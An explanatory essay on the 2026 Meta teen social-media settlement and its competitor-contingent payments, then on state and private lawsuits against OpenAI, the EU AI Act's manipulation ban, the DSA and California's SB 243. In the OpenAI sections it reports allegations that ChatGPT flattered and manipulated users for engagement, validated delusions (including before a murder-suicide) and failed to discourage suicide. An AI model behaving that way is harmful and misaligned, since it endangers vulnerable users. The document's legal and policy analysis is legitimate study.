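In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland over alleged harm to children. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with those four states and most other states. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). A judge approved the deal within a day.

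Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes the new rules for users under 18. Most of the terms last ten years.

| Part of the product | Rule for teenagers |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent agrees to lift the limit |
| Night | By default, no access between midnight and 6 am |
| School hours | Most notifications muted by default from 8 am to 3 pm |
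| Long sessions | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use |
| Likes | Counts hidden by default |
| Feed | A non-personalised feed is available to those who choose it |
| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require this |

The time limit and the night-time block don't apply to direct messages. Meta must also get better at telling children, teenagers and adults apart.

The settlement's time limits apply by default, but personalised feeds and autoplay also stay on unless someone turns them off. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University said in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that few users change their default settings. She also doubted that a chronological feed was the best alternative, because users dislike it and it may not serve them better. Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't address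 infinite scroll, which loads new posts as long as a user keeps scrolling. Meta can also still rank posts for engagement within the two-hour limit.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but it doesn't otherwise have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers probably won't see whether the protections work.

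### How much Meta will pay, and to whom

Official statements give different totals. *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the District of Columbia's attorney general counted $12.1 billion in guaranteed payments and $5 billion that depends on Meta's rivals, for a total of $17.1 billion. Meta counts $12.7 billion and $5.3 billion, or about $18 billion.

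Meta's total probably includes a separate $1 billion settlement with Texas. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also gives a combined total of about $18 billion for the two deals. But California's attorney general also cited $12.7 billion as the guaranteed amount, so Texas may not explain the whole difference. Most of the states also settled older privacy claims for $459 million, which some of the figures may include.

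The reported number of states varies for a similar reason. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) counts 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Meta's announcement gives both 51 and 52, and the larger number probably includes Texas. New Mexico and Florida did not join. New Mexico has won several cases against Meta, including a $25 billion judgment. Florida is still suing and has accused the other states of settling for "peanuts".

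Meta will pay the $12.7 billion settlement in annual instalments over ten years. If the instalments are equal, they would be worth about $9.8 billion today at a 5% discount rate. Jackson cites an estimate that the settlement will cost Meta about three months' profit.

Meta owes the same amount in guaranteed payments whether its apps become healthier or more compulsive, so the payments do little to change what it earns from another hour of scrolling. The new rules restrict the design directly. Individuals and school districts can still sue, because the settlement covers only the attorneys general's claims, and the threat of those lawsuits gives Meta some reason to go beyond the rules.

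### Paying rivals' regulators

Meta says that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. This argument serves Meta's interests, since the company wants its rivals restricted, but it is still plausible.

The contingent payment is meant to solve this problem. Meta says the states will receive the last $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pays a matching amount. Half of the money depends on each company. Bansal and Hendrix report that the settlement also names Snap. If the rivals accept similar obligations, Meta will tighten its own limits.

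The deal could make Meta want the same rules that the states want, even though Meta would pay more if other companies adopt them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the restrictions cost Meta $1 billion a year if teenagers can move to TikTok, but only $300 million a year if every app has the same rules. Common rules would then save Meta $7 billion over ten years, so it would come out ahead even after paying $5.3 billion to get them.

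The 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies addressed the companies' fear of losing customers to competitors that hadn't signed. Companies that signed paid less if this happened. Gioino notes that Meta's deal works the opposite way, because Meta pays more when others join.

Daphne Keller objects that a corporation is paying state officials a "bounty" to impose particular rules on its competitors, and she has found no precedent for this. An attorney general who stands to collect part of $5 billion may press TikTok to copy Meta's rules even if different rules would protect children better. Meta helped write those rules, presumably with its own products in mind. A time limit may hurt an app that depends on long viewing sessions more than it hurts Instagram.

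TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama about a month later. It will pay the state $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. More than 60% of the money therefore depends on other states settling. This gives Alabama a financial reason to hope that they accept a deal whose product commitments Keller considers weak compared with Meta's.

Common rules may also achieve less than intended. A teenager who spent an hour a day each on Meta's apps, TikTok and YouTube would still spend three hours in total, and could then open a game or a companion chatbot.

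### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how governments can restrict speech, including online. Keller argues that it bars many of the laws state legislators have proposed to protect children, and that settlements let officials get the same results. Users whose access changes, including children, have no say in these settlements.

Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that it isn't clear whether anyone, even the users it censors, has any legal way to challenge the settlement. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represents people suing social media companies, replied in effect that private parties can agree to what they like.

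Meta could have muted notifications during school hours without asking a court, but it agreed to these terms during a trial in which, according to Gioino, it had warned that damages could exceed $1.4 trillion. A company under that much pressure might give up its users' freedoms as well as its own.

The objection applies more strongly to some terms of the settlement than others. Muting notifications still lets teenagers read whatever they want later. Ruane is more worried about the duty to keep sexual content from minors, because officials could use it to restrict material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health. She also expects the age checks to make Meta collect more data about everyone, including adults. The settlement may harm someone who wants to read anonymously more than it helps a teenager.

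### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawyers are now using many of the same arguments against chatbots. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

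The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They cite its sycophancy and imitation of human feelings as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

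Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, after its attorney general widened an investigation of the company to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The state also wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, meaning that it harms the whole community. OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury, but a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

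In September, Florida asked for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Such an order would affect OpenAI's plans far more than a fine would. Because it would apply only to OpenAI, users and perhaps some staff could move to rivals without these restrictions. Minors who use ChatGPT for schoolwork would lose access along with those it harms.

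The best-known private lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, defective design, negligence and failure to warn. They allege that the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Adapting an existing tool may cost little, so this allegation, if true, would help them argue that a safeguard would not have been a heavy burden, but it would not prove that blocking the conversations would have saved him.

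OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and it attributed his death partly to his "misuse" of the product, including breaches of its terms of use. Misuse has a different meaning in product liability law, where it doesn't require an intent to hurt anyone. The defence is weaker if the company could foresee the use. A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some will be young and in despair, regardless of its terms of use.

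In February 2026, a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI in California's courts and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine's case among them. In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits that it expected to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family says that ChatGPT persuaded him life was suffering. In the other two, the plaintiffs say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Raine's case still had no reported verdict.

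Two cases are difficult to classify as either misuse or a design problem. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. He intended to kill her, but his estate says that OpenAI designed the chatbot to flatter and validate users, and that he would not have killed her without it.

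OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the case about Soelberg's suicide because a state court was already hearing a case about his mother's death. The judge refused in April. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026), he reasoned that a design could encourage harm to others without encouraging self-harm in the same way. The judge decided only that both cases can proceed.

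The lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are closer to ordinary misuse. Plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan. OpenAI replies that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow disputes OpenAI's claim that the First Amendment protects the company.

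OpenAI has a good point about facts anyone could find in a library, because making a developer pay for every crime its users commit could lead it to withhold useful information from everyone else. The argument doesn't apply well to Raine's case, where the plaintiffs object to how the chatbot behaved over many conversations.

Section 230 also suits chatbots less well as a defence than it suits social networks, because the company's own model writes the answers. The dispute is now over whether those answers are a product or protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's suit against the companion app Character.AI to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to call its output speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

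If the plaintiffs win, OpenAI will have a strong reason to measure sycophancy and dependence before a release. But a company that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot recite a helpline number and end the conversation whenever someone mentions feeling low. That would protect the company in court but might leave a lonely person worse off.

### Rules made in advance

A lawsuit usually begins after somebody has been hurt and can connect the injury to a product. A regulator can act earlier and doesn't need a victim who is willing to sue.

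Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A similar ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

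Because the ban takes effects into account, a company can't escape it simply by showing that it wanted longer conversations, not harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban recognise that a model can learn manipulative techniques from human feedback. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of €40 billion, the maximum would be €2.8 billion, which is enough to affect design decisions.

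It is hard to prove that a particular system meets every condition. A regulator is unlikely to find that one manipulative goodbye from a companion app causes significant harm, although a year of them might. Loneliness also doesn't obviously count as one of the listed vulnerabilities. A much broader ban would risk prohibiting useful apps, such as one that nags people to take their medicine, because they also try to change people's behaviour.

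The EU has gone further with social media under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, and it found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, a feature that Meta's American settlement does not restrict.

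This was not a final decision, and TikTok rejected the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Such a fine would target the features that produce long sessions, not just the length of the sessions. But the law depends heavily on companies' own risk assessments, which can reveal little. X, for example, did not mention Grok in its assessments. A platform might also replace infinite scroll with something equally hard to resist that the regulator hasn't yet studied.

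California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

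Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses and $1,000 per violation. If 10,000 users had valid claims, the company would owe at least $10 million, so it has a reason to follow the rules. But the rules cover only a small part of what makes a companion app profitable. They don't require an app to show a reminder to a 15-year-old who talks to it for two and a half hours every night. The extra duties apply only if the operator knows a user's age, which may discourage it from finding out.

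An earlier version of SB 243 would have addressed the profit incentive more directly by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom feared that few products could meet that standard and that the bill might unintentionally stop minors from using these chatbots at all.
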